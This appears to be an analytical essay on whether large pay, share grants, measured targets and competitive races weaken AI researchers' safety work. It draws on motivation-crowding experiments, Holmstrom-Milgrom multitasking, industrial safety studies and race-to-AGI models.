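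Other economists have criticized the experiments on lost interest. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 tests. The typical sample was 15 people, and no test reported all three of time spent, output and output per minute. Researchers can therefore choose whichever measure shows an effect. Someone who spends less time on puzzles but solves just as many looks less motivated when measured by time spent and more productive when measured by output per minute. Small samples make the problem worse. With 15 people in each group, a true effect of −0.40 would reach statistical significance in fewer than one experiment in five, so a long run of significant results from experiments of that size would be suspicious.

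They then ran a version of Deci's experiment in which volunteers tasted and rated cookies. Constança Esteves-Sorenson told Madrian in an interview in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie* that volunteers who earned 75 cents per cookie in the first session rated 62% more cookies than unpaid volunteers. When the pay unexpectedly stopped, they still rated slightly more cookies than the unpaid volunteers, though their ratings showed signs of becoming sloppier, which Esteves-Sorenson attributes to disappointment over the lost pay. Disappointment might also explain some of the older results, since many experiments in this tradition withdrew the money without warning.

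It is a less convincing explanation of the street festival experiment, where output fell after a one-hour bonus. Huffman and Bognanno told the workers at the start that the bonus would last only an hour, and found little sign that tiredness caused the drop. But one small experiment can't outweigh the doubts about the other evidence. Overall, the evidence suggests that rewards can reduce interest in an enjoyable task, though probably by less than the published averages, and that the effect depends heavily on how people experience the reward.

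### From puzzles to AI research

AI researchers are paid far more than the participants in these experiments, and over a much longer period. Gneezy and Rustichini's best-paid students could earn at most about $43 extra, while the average Anthropic employee held about $44 million in shares at the listing. Most of the experiments lasted a session or two, whereas frontier labs pay their researchers every month. Behaviourist critics pointed out in the 1970s that you can't learn much about the effects of repeated rewards over years from a single reward. Nobody knows how the effect changes when rewards are this much larger and continue for this much longer, so the d values shouldn't be used to estimate how much interest a highly paid researcher loses.

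The form of the pay is a better guide, and it suggests less harm. Researchers receive their salary whether they spend the week on interpretability or on evaluations, so it resembles the rewards that did no significant damage in laboratory experiments. In Lehtivuori's combined workplace data, people with higher base salaries reported slightly more intrinsic motivation (a correlation of 0.19). Performance pay had no clear relationship with intrinsic motivation (0.05), and the relationship was slightly negative (−0.10) when employees found the pay controlling. These are only correlations, and interested employees may earn more because they do better work.

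Shares are harder to classify. Vesting depends on staying employed, not on doing any particular task, so a share grant is closer to a salary than to a payment for each puzzle. But an employee with millions of dollars in unvested shares may well feel controlled by them, and in self-determination theory the loss of interest depends on that feeling, whatever the contract says. Attention probably matters too. Expected rewards do little to reduce interest when people are not thinking about them, but it must be hard to ignore shares whose value moves as fast as Anthropic's did after the listing. Researchers who care about their subject might be less affected than most people, and some scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to choose their own problems.

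Some evidence about these people points the other way. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* reports in its abstract that, in an experiment with members of the general public, large incentives strongly crowded out motivation among those who had the most to begin with. A small incentive worked as well as a large one while it lasted. Similarly, Huffman and Bognanno found that the drop after the bonus was especially large among conscientious workers. If these findings hold for AI researchers, a lab that introduced large bonuses for specific safety results would risk reducing interest in the work among the staff who were already most motivated.

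Studies of skilled workers are scarcer but more reassuring. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026) cites a 2006 study in which pay did not undermine the motivation of developers on Apache, a large open-source project. These developers resemble AI researchers much more than students solving puzzles do, since they do technical work that many people do for free. The Incentive Research Foundation's *Academic Research in Action* (2022) cites a study of professionals in Taiwan that also found no harm from performance pay, although the foundation belongs to the incentive industry and has an interest in that finding.

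Even a real loss of interest might not show up at work. Frontier labs rarely stop paying, so the drop that Deci measured would appear mainly in what researchers do without pay, such as reading about safety in the evening or continuing to work on it after selling their shares and leaving. It is also unclear whether the loss would spread to other kinds of work. Gneezy and Rustichini noted that psychologists had not tested whether students who lost interest in one puzzle would also lose interest in a different one. If the loss is limited to the rewarded task, paying someone to make models more capable would reduce their interest in capabilities but not in safety, which could make safety work more attractive by comparison.

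The largest gap in the argument is still the step from interest to concern about harm, since nobody in Deci's experiments believed that leaving a puzzle unsolved would hurt anyone. Under self-determination theory, rewards that feel controlling could also weaken a sense of duty, because a duty that people have accepted as their own also depends on feeling that they act by choice. Testing this requires paying people to do something they already believe is right.

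## When pay changes the moral meaning of an act

Economists have run tests of this kind on parents, blood donors and villagers who give to a local clinic or school. They have two main explanations for how money could weaken a sense of duty. Payment can turn a duty into a transaction, so people feel free to buy their way out of it or to do only what they are paid to do. It can also make a good deed weaker evidence of good character, because observers can no longer tell whether the person did it for the money.

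### Buying the right to be late

The best-known evidence for the transaction explanation comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when a parent was late, a teacher had to stay with the child. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine in week 17 without explaining why. The other four never had one. Averaging the weekly counts gives these numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week.

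| Centres | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Before the fine, parents paid nothing for being late, so an ordinary price effect would have reduced lateness. The popular explanation is that parents used to feel guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned the teacher's time into a service they could buy. The service was also cheap compared with a babysitter, who charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

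Gneezy and Rustichini emphasize a different explanation, in which parents learned from the fine that the centre was lenient. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents did not know whether the centre might expel their child if they were late too often. The fine led parents to expect nothing worse than a small charge. Lateness then rose over several weeks, as it would if parents were testing a limit. On this account, it stayed high after the fine ended because parents still knew that the centre was lenient, and their sense of duty need not have changed. The data fit both this explanation and the moral one, so the Haifa study is weaker evidence of moral crowding out than its reputation suggests.

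Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, tried to separate a fine's effect on behaviour from its effect on moral judgement by describing the same day-care situation to people recruited online. Respondents expected less lateness with a fine, but the fine did not change how they judged lateness morally. The first result is easy to discount, because people may well overstate how punctual they would be in an imaginary situation. The second is a bigger problem for the popular explanation, which depends on a change in moral judgement.

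A Swiss survey from the 1990s seems to show the same effect with a reward instead of a fine. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would vote to accept a nuclear waste repository in their community. About 51% said yes. When the interviewers added that residents would be compensated, support fell to about 25%, and it was no higher for larger offers than for smaller ones. According to the transaction explanation, people who were willing to accept the site as a civic duty were unwilling to sell their consent.

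But nobody in the survey received any money or lived with the consequences of their answer. *Incentives for prosocial activities* points out that people in face-to-face interviews may give the answer they think society approves of, and that they like to see themselves as people who can't be bought. A more recent randomized choice experiment, *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite. Economic incentives reduced free riding, defined as wanting the benefits of nuclear power without accepting the waste.

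### When a good deed proves less

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole (2006) modeled the other explanation, which is about character. People in the model do good deeds because they care about the cause, want any reward on offer, and want to look caring rather than greedy. Observers see the deed and the reward but have to guess the mix of motives.

Suppose 40 out of 100 people are altruists who give blood unpaid, and nobody else gives. Anyone who gives blood must then be an altruist. If full recognition as an altruist is worth 10 units, each donor gets all 10. Now the blood bank offers a payment, and 30 of the other 60 start to give. The chance that a donor is an altruist falls from 100% to 57% (40 out of 70), and the value of the recognition falls to 5.7.

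Each altruist has lost 4.3 units of recognition. If the payment is worth only 2 units to them, giving blood is 2.3 units less attractive than before, and altruists who were only just willing to give will stop. If ten of them stop, the donors are 30 altruists and 30 others, so the recognition falls again, to 5. The blood bank then has 60 donors, up from 40 before the payment. The total would fall below 40 only if more altruists left than other people joined. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1973 study by William Upton in which payment brought in new blood donors but reduced donations from people who had regularly given for free.

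The altruists who stop giving blood still care just as much about patients, but donating now earns them less credit. This is still a fall in m in the effort model, because m covers every reason for effort other than pay.

When people can choose how much effort to make, the simplest version of Bénabou and Tirole's model gives average effort as

e = (g + vy)/c + μ/(1 + θ²y²)

Here y is the pay and c the cost of effort, as before. People's average concern for the cause is g, their average desire for money is v, and the weight they put on looking caring is μ. The parameter θ compares how much people differ in their desire for money with how much they differ in their concern for the cause. The fraction 1/(1 + θ²y²) is the share of extra effort that observers attribute to concern. It equals one when there is no pay and shrinks towards zero as pay grows, and it shrinks faster if people differ a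 lot in their desire for money.

With g = 4, v = 1, c = 1, μ = 20 and θ = 0.2, effort is 24 without pay, 19 with pay of 5 and 18 with pay of 10. It returns to 24 when pay reaches about 19, and is slightly above 25 when pay is 20. A moderate reward therefore produces less effort than no reward, while a large one produces slightly more. But at a pay of 20, m has fallen from 24 to about 5.

Bénabou and Tirole also show that even a slight fear of looking greedy can cause a sharp drop in prosocial behavior at very small rewards, if people differ much more in greed than in concern. That could explain why a tiny payment sometimes works worse than no payment.

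The audience can also be the person themselves, as in overjustification theory. Someone who took money for a good deed may later be unsure whether they did it for the money. In this version, payment can reduce the motive even for a deed that nobody else sees.

If image matters, pay should undermine motivation most when other people are watching. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested this in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009). Participants pressed keyboard keys to earn donations for a charity, some in private and some knowing they would have to tell the others how they had done. Some also earned money for themselves. Unpaid participants worked harder when they had an audience. Pay raised effort in private but not in public. The transaction explanation gives no obvious reason why an audience should matter, so this experiment favours the image explanation.

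There is similar evidence that people do their civic duty partly to be seen doing it. Bénabou and Tirole describe Patricia Funk's research on postal voting in Switzerland, which made voting easier but made it harder to see who had voted. Turnout did not rise overall, and it fell in small communities, where neighbours had presumably noticed who went to the polls.

### What happens when donors get paid

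Mellström and Johannesson (2008) write in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* that they were the first to use actual behaviour to test Titmuss's claim about paying blood donors. They invited 262 Swedish students who had not recently given blood to take the health examination that new donors need. They offered one group no payment, a second group 50 kronor (about $7) for taking the examination, and a third group the choice of keeping the 50 kronor or giving it to a children's cancer charity.

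| Share agreeing to the examination | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor, with the charity option |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |

About a third of the men agreed, whatever the offer. The differences were statistically significant among women but not in the whole sample. Mellström and Johannesson suggest that women may care more about social esteem, but they had not predicted a difference between the sexes or designed the experiment to detect one. When they allowed for the students' faculties, the drop among women who were offered money was no longer significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.062). The students were also unusually interested in the subject. An ethics committee had required the recruiters to say that the study was about blood donation, and the researchers had to exclude 98 of the 381 participants because they were already donors.

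In the experiment, nobody in the cash group refused the money, but 29 of the 39 people in the charity group who agreed to the examination gave theirs to charity. Bénabou and Tirole's model can explain both results. Turning down money can look like showing off, so people who would rather not have it may take it anyway, but the option to donate it gives them an easy way to show what they care about. Paying AI researchers partly in donations would rely on the same effect.

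Larger trials at real blood drives have produced results more favourable to payment. In *Will There Be Blood?*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012) analysed nearly 14,000 American Red Cross drives and also ran an experiment. They found that rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards did so by more, without raising the share of donors who were ineligible to give. The public radio station WRVO (2013) reported that a $10 gift card raised the donation rate by 7 percentage points from the usual 13%, and that in Switzerland a lottery ticket worth a little over $5 raised it by about 5 points from about 42%. Part of the American increase came from donors who left neighbouring drives that offered no reward. In Argentina, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues found in *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives on Voluntary Undirected Blood Donations* that only the more valuable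 rewards increased donations.

Mario Macis, one of the economists behind these trials, wrote on a World Bank blog that such results "clearly refute the previous findings". That seems about right as a reply to Titmuss, but it is too strong as a verdict on crowding out in general. The trials mostly offered gifts rather than cash, and many blood drives give them to anyone who turns up, whether or not they give blood. *Incentives for prosocial activities* suggests that donors may take such gifts as thanks rather than payment. A rise in donations also doesn't show that the donors' own motives survived.

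Donors' behavior after the rewards stop is more informative. According to *Incentives for prosocial activities*, they did not give less than they had before the rewards began. *Rewarding Altruism?*, by the same three economists, reports one exception. People who received a surprise reward were less likely to give blood afterwards than people who received nothing. The theories about lost interest imply that a surprise reward should be harmless. A change of meaning fits better, since people who thought they were making a gift would find out they had been paid for it. This is a single comparison, though, from an experiment in which rewards raised donations overall.

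### Giving more than the reward requires

Governments and charities often pay farmers, herders and fishers to protect forests, water or wildlife. Critics worry that people who once looked after the land out of a sense of responsibility will stop when the payments end. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 people who depend on such resources made 44,540 conservation decisions. On average, the payments increased conservation, and it did not fall below its original level after they ended. The payments worked better when local people benefited from the conservation than when outsiders did, but there was no crowding out afterwards in either case. Vorlaufer and colleagues caution that the experiments have methodological problems. The experiments are also games that last an hour or so,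 whereas payments might take years to weaken a sense of responsibility.

Few experiments can separate a change in motive from the direct effect of the money. Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025) did so in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, a study of 2,058 people in rural Senegal. Each person decided twice how much money to keep and how much to give to the village mosque, clinic or school. In one round they started with 1,200 CFA francs, worth about $2 or half a day's farm wages. In the other they started with 1,000 francs and earned a bonus of 200 if they gave at least 200.

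Someone who gives 500 francs and keeps 700 in the round without a bonus would also keep 700 if they gave 500 in the bonus round. They have already passed the threshold, so the bonus gives them no financial reason to change the amount. If they give less, something other than the financial incentive has changed. People in this position gave 13% less on average when there was a bonus. The drop was larger among people who had given more without one, and among those who were wealthier or better educated.

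This matters for AI safety because it is rare evidence that rewarding one part of a contribution can reduce the unrewarded part. A frontier lab pays for the safety work in someone's job description, but not for spending an evening checking a colleague's evaluation or asking an uncomfortable question at a meeting.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 13% drop. First, interviewers were meant to toss a coin to decide which round came first, but 69% of participants played the round without a bonus first, and Lancker and colleagues suspect that some interviewers skipped the toss. The order matters because the drop appeared mainly when the bonus came second. They think a bonus does more harm once people are used to giving without one, but people may simply give less the second time they are asked, and two rounds per person are too few to distinguish these explanations. Second, the starting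 sums could have affected the result. A person who always gives half of the cash in front of them would give 600 francs out of 1,200 and 500 out of 1,000, a 17% drop without any change in motivation. However, that habit should produce a drop whichever round came first, so the order effect is evidence against this explanation.

### When incentives and morals work together

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes give the most useful account of why results vary so much. They argue that people treat an incentive as information about whoever introduced it and about the kind of situation it applies to. An incentive tends to crowd out ethical motives when it suggests that the person in charge is greedy or distrustful, when it makes a moral decision look like a commercial one, or when it feels like an attempt at control. It can strengthen those motives when people see it as a way of upholding a norm they already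 share. For example, when group members fine shirkers at some cost to themselves, the fine is hard to mistake for a way of making money.

A French town came close to repeating the Haifa study with a different message. From January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine fined parents who collected children late from its 32 after-school centres. In *La construction d'une sanction* (2014), Deschamps and Pénin report that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, a drop of nearly 40%. They attribute the drop to three features of the scheme. The town consulted parents before introducing the fine. It justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, and said little about the cost. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude a child.

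The threat of exclusion makes the result harder to interpret. Gneezy and Rustichini thought that parents in Haifa took the fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen. Parents in Asnières had no reason to think so, so the French scheme may have worked because it was stricter, not because it was better explained. The scheme also had no comparison group, and lateness was already rare in Asnières, at about 0.6% of pick-ups before the fine, compared with roughly 5% in Haifa.

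Still, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's account helps explain why blood donors tolerate gift cards and why the charity option restored donations among the Swedish women. It also implies that the size of a researcher's pay may matter less than what they think the pay is for. A lab could present the same large share grant as a way for staff who worry about AI to take part in the mission, or as a reward for helping win a race.

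### Safety researchers on very high pay

Studying AI risk at a small charity for a modest salary is fairly good evidence that someone is worried about AI. Doing the same work at a frontier lab is much weaker evidence, because the job would attract many people who are not worried at all. Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. This looks like an attempt to learn what the pay obscures about their motives, though a candidate who wants the money can easily guess the right answer.

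Public warnings have the same problem, and it is worse when a warning might be good for business. Suppose that half of a lab's researchers are seriously worried, and that nine in ten of those say so in public. If speaking up brings no benefit, perhaps one in twenty of the others will also warn of danger, and an outsider who hears a warning can be 95% sure that it is sincere. Now suppose that talk of danger makes the company's models sound powerful and its staff sound responsible, so half of the unworried researchers give warnings too. The outsider can then be only 64% sure. Outsiders have more reason to suspect that the worried researchers' warnings are marketing, even though those researchers are as sincere as before.

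Jacob Coxon's warning was easier to believe because he had given up his Anthropic shares. Evan Hubinger agreed with it but stayed, so a sceptic can more easily discount his agreement, however sincere it is.

High pay can also make concern more convincing, if acting on it puts money at risk. A researcher with a large shareholding who openly argues for a delay risks some of that wealth, while someone with no shares gives up nothing by making the same argument. So wealth weakens the evidence from holding a safety job or making statements that risk nothing, but strengthens the evidence from a real sacrifice. Colleagues are also harder to fool than the public, because they see whether someone raises awkward results when a launch is close. The loss of credit should therefore be greatest among strangers, whose opinion probably matters least to the researcher.

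Even if pay greatly reduces the credit researchers get for safety work, they may not do much less of it. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, pay removes the part of the motive that depends on recognition but doesn't change how much people care about the cause. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to work on safety whether or not anyone admires them for it. The image explanation applies better to people who are mildly concerned and want others to think well of them, and there are probably many such people at any large company.

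The transaction explanation raises a different worry, that researchers come to see safety as a service they sell. A researcher might run the evaluations the job requires, deliver an accurate report and feel the rest is up to management. That attitude is reasonable in most jobs but could be dangerous in safety work, because the person who runs a test often knows best what it failed to cover, and nobody else may think to ask. *Incentives for prosocial activities* mentions a related habit called moral self-licensing, in which people who have done one good deed feel entitled to do less afterwards. A researcher who spends all week on safety, or who has promised to give away a fortune in shares, might feel they have already done their part.

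However, surgeons also earn a lot, yet few people conclude that they see their patients only as customers. Professions with strong norms seem able to combine high pay with a sense of duty. The form of researchers' pay also makes crowding out less likely. The Haifa fine and the Swedish payment each put a price on a particular act, whereas a researcher's salary and shares put no price on objecting to a release. A bonus for each safety problem reported would be much closer to the experiments, and payments to whistleblowers raise the same issue.

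If the order effect in Senegal is real, early employees may be the most vulnerable to crowding out. Many of them joined when their shares might have become worthless, and they grew wealthy only after years of work that they could regard as a sacrifice. Those who joined in 2026 knew about the money from the start, so their work had less of an earlier meaning to lose. But the people in Senegal gave less while a bonus was on offer, which is weak evidence about researchers whose shares have made them rich.

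No published study appears to have tested either explanation on AI researchers. An experimenter could easily test part of the image explanation by showing people the same warning about AI, telling only some of them how many shares its author owns, and asking everyone how sincere it sounds. It would be much harder to find out whether researchers who lose credit for sincerity then do less to make AI safe, because that would require measuring their unpaid safety work.

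## How measured targets and competition divert effort from safety

Researchers can do less safety work while caring about safety as much as ever. Their time is limited, and employers tend to reward results they can measure. At a frontier lab, better capabilities show up in benchmark scores, launches and revenue, but there is no similar record of accidents that were prevented.

### Two tasks, one of them rewarded

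Economists call this the multitasking problem. The classic analysis, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Standardized tests cover basic skills, so the pay would give teachers a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, workers can take some pleasure in their job and will do a certain amount without incentive pay. Most earlier models had ignored this willing effort. It matters when a job has several tasks, because a reward for one task can draw people away from another they were doing willingly.

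A small version of the model fits an AI researcher. Suppose that e_c units of effort on capabilities and e_s units on safety cost the researcher

½e_c² + ½e_s² + γe_c e_s

where γ measures how much more tiring work on one task becomes when the researcher is also working on the other. Each unit of capability work brings a reward b, which could be a bonus, a better chance of promotion or the respect of colleagues. Nothing outside the researcher rewards safety work, so a unit of it is worth only the safety motive, m. The researcher maximizes

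be_c + me_s − (½e_c² + ½e_s² + γe_c e_s)

Setting the derivative for each kind of effort to zero gives e_c = b − γe_s and e_s = m − γe_c. Solving the two together gives

e_s = (m − γb)/(1 − γ²)

e_c = (b − γm)/(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.5, the results for three researchers are as follows.

| | Reward for capability work (b) | Safety motive (m) | Capability effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
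| Starting point | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Higher reward | 6 | 4 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| Weaker motive | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Raising the reward from 2 to 6 cuts safety effort by two-thirds, even though the motive stays at 4. Halving the motive while leaving the reward at 2 cuts safety effort by the same amount. The two changes therefore can't be distinguished by safety effort alone, but capability effort rises four times as much when the reward is raised as when the motive is halved. To keep safety effort at 4 after the reward rises, the motive would have to grow from 4 to 6.

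γ could be negative for safety work that also improves the product, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably. With γ = −0.5, the same rise in b would increase safety effort from 6.67 to 9.33. Commercial rewards should therefore do the most harm to safety work that customers have no use for, such as checking whether a model would deceive its developers in situations that are rare in ordinary use.

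Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out what an employer should do about it. If the worker doesn't mind risk and the employer cannot measure safety effort at all, the best reward for capability work is

b = B_c − γB_s

where B_c and B_s are the values to the employer of one more unit of each kind of effort. With γ = 0.5, an employer who values safety effort twice as much as capability effort should pay nothing extra for capability results. This helps explain why so many employers pay a fixed salary even for work they could measure. But B_s covers only what the employer gains from safety. A lab that ignores harm to outsiders will set b too high from society's point of view, however well it manages its staff.

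Another solution is to put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. Frontier labs do this to some extent by having separate safety teams. A full-time safety researcher has less opportunity to do product work, but whoever decides how many people and chips the safety team gets may well have a launch date to meet.

The size of b at any lab is hard to estimate. A typical researcher's daily work barely affects the value of their shares, so most of b probably comes from promotion and status, and labs publish very little about how they decide promotions. If a researcher who completes a successful training run advances faster than one who finds a reason to stop a run, b is high even when both earn the same salary.

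### Recalls, injuries and the price of metal

Other industries have better records of both incentives and accidents. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, studied whether companies had more product recalls when stock options made up more of their chief executives' pay. Gilroy (2015), in a university article with the same title, described the sample as 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011. The larger the share of a chief executive's pay that came from options over two years, the more likely a recall was the following year. According to an article quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), the probability of a recall rose by 35% when options rose from a quarter of pay to three-quarters.

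Wowak and his co-authors attribute the result to how stock options pay out. An option gains value when the share price rises above the purchase price, but its holder loses nothing more once the price falls below it, so a bold decision looks better than it should. This mechanism differs somewhat from multitasking. The study does not prove cause and effect, because a board that wants a daring strategy may both grant more options and choose a more daring chief executive.

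The result also applies only partly to AI researchers. The average Anthropic staff option had a purchase price far below the listing price. If the shares halved from the listing price, that option would lose 52% of its value, slightly more than a share would. Only people with recent options, priced near the current share price, have the one-sided payoff that Wowak describes. Options also had almost no effect on founders in the study, perhaps because they wanted to protect what they had built, and Anthropic's founders still run the company.

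*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect, using data on American metal mines. It relies on short-term swings in world metal prices, which have nothing to do with how careful any one mine is. A higher price gives a mine more money to spend on safety, but it also raises the value of the output lost when miners spend time on safety instead of digging. Injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially when prices rose, so the second effect was larger. Injuries fell when price changes gave a mine more cash without making extra production more valuable.

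The evidence from mines supports Dario Amodei's view that cash in the bank makes it easier for Anthropic to be careful. But the rapid growth in demand for Anthropic's products is more like a jump in the price of metal, because it increases the revenue lost with each week of delay.

Listed companies are also judged against analysts' earnings forecasts. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel reported in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that injury rates were about 12% higher at firms that just met or narrowly beat the forecasts than at other firms. Among these firms, injuries were more common where the company had cut discretionary spending or where employees produced more. Managers seem to neglect safety less when injuries cost the company more money. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in states where injuries raised a company's insurance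 costs more, and in firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms with more analysts following them have fewer injuries, and that managers discuss safety more often on earnings calls with more analysts present. Both findings are correlations, and they are compatible, since analysts may help safety by observing firms and still harm it by giving managers quarterly targets to meet.

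Coal mining offers evidence on what happens when accidents become hard to ignore. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues found that in the second year after a mine disaster, mines in the same state had 18–80% lower accident rates and 11% lower productivity. Miners presumably valued their lives just as much before the disaster, but the expected cost of an accident had changed. Using standard values for lives and injuries, they estimate that the lost output cost 2.51 times what the safety improvement was worth. That ratio would be very different in an industry where an accident could kill people far outside the workplace.

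### Why a cautious company might still race

A company that wants to be careful has a similar problem to the researcher's, because speed wins customers and it has to keep up with its rivals. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange.

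Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, analyse a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. The winner gains an enormous amount, while a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

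Their main result is that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. They also find a critical number of firms above which firms no longer expect to gain from reaching AGI but race anyway, even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm that had dropped out just as hard, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

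A simpler race than theirs reproduces this logic. Each of n firms puts a fraction x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the speed in the industry. If a firm that chose x wins, a disaster follows with probability x/2. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 1 if there is one. When each firm makes its best choice given what the others do, all of them choose

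x = 2(n − 1)/(3n − 1)

| Firms | Resources spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 55% | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 57% | 29% | −0.14 |

Every firm's concern about disaster stays the same throughout this example. With four firms, each expects to lose 0.09, but a firm that gave up while the others carried on would expect to lose 0.27. If one firm cuts its spending on speed to 10%, the other three reduce theirs only slightly, from 55% to 50%. The chance of disaster falls from 27% to 24%, and the cautious firm's chance of winning drops from 25% to 6%. If all four cut to 10% together, the chance of disaster is 5% and each firm expects to gain 0.19.

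Competitive pressure explains why a company might warn about AI while hurrying to build it. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* in June 2026 that, within a fortnight, both companies had published warnings about the speed of AI development, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public. Either hypocrisy or a sincere wish for everyone to slow down would produce that pattern. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

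Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. In an industry with few firms, more resources can make the race safer, because the firms can do more safety work alongside development. In a crowded industry, they make the race more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore make the race more dangerous if there are only a few labs. The researchers also see potential benefits in mergers, credible promises to go slower and a cautious government-backed developer, but each only in some circumstances.

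Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Mattias Polborn, one of the same three economists, reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) considers a race in which crossing an unknown threshold threatens everyone. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes the race less reckless. The claim that competition diverts effort from safety is therefore better supported than any claim about the ideal number of labs.

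### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race among three labs. The race starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the labs chose a common speed to maximize their joint payoff, this would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

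Labs in the model have three reasons to hurry: they prefer profits sooner, each bears only a third of the danger its speed adds, and arriving early improves its odds of winning the market. If only the first two applied, a lab would accept a month's delay that reduced cumulative hazard by at least 0.75 percentage points. At racing speed, a month's delay reduces it by 8.3 points, and Gan attributes the rest of the hurry to the contest for the market. But Gan assumed that racing labs devote half of their computing power to capability research and then set the strength of the contest to match. The calculation therefore illustrates how much rivalry could matter, but does not measure how badly any lab wants to win.

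The same model gives a reason to be careful about judging labs by their safety budgets. Gan assumes that labs at full speed use 5% of their computing power for safety. Forcing every lab to use 25% would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, still far above the 4.1% under a common speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, although its audits could reduce risk by increasing safety effort.

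Extra safety work need not take computing power from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers taking it from customers instead. Doing this early, within a limit on how much service customers lose, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. This is a different commercial sacrifice, since customers notice slower service immediately.

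Rivalry also has causes other than money. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, argues that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk each sincerely believe the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI, and that since all three are already rich, it is too cynical to explain their behaviour by money alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did, but each learns only after a delay whether the other has stopped. If each thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, both continue until disaster strikes, a problem that paying their researchers less would not solve.

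### Computing power, staff and testing time at the labs

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case of a safety team losing out. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. By May 2024 both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team's allocation had never come close to 20% and OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

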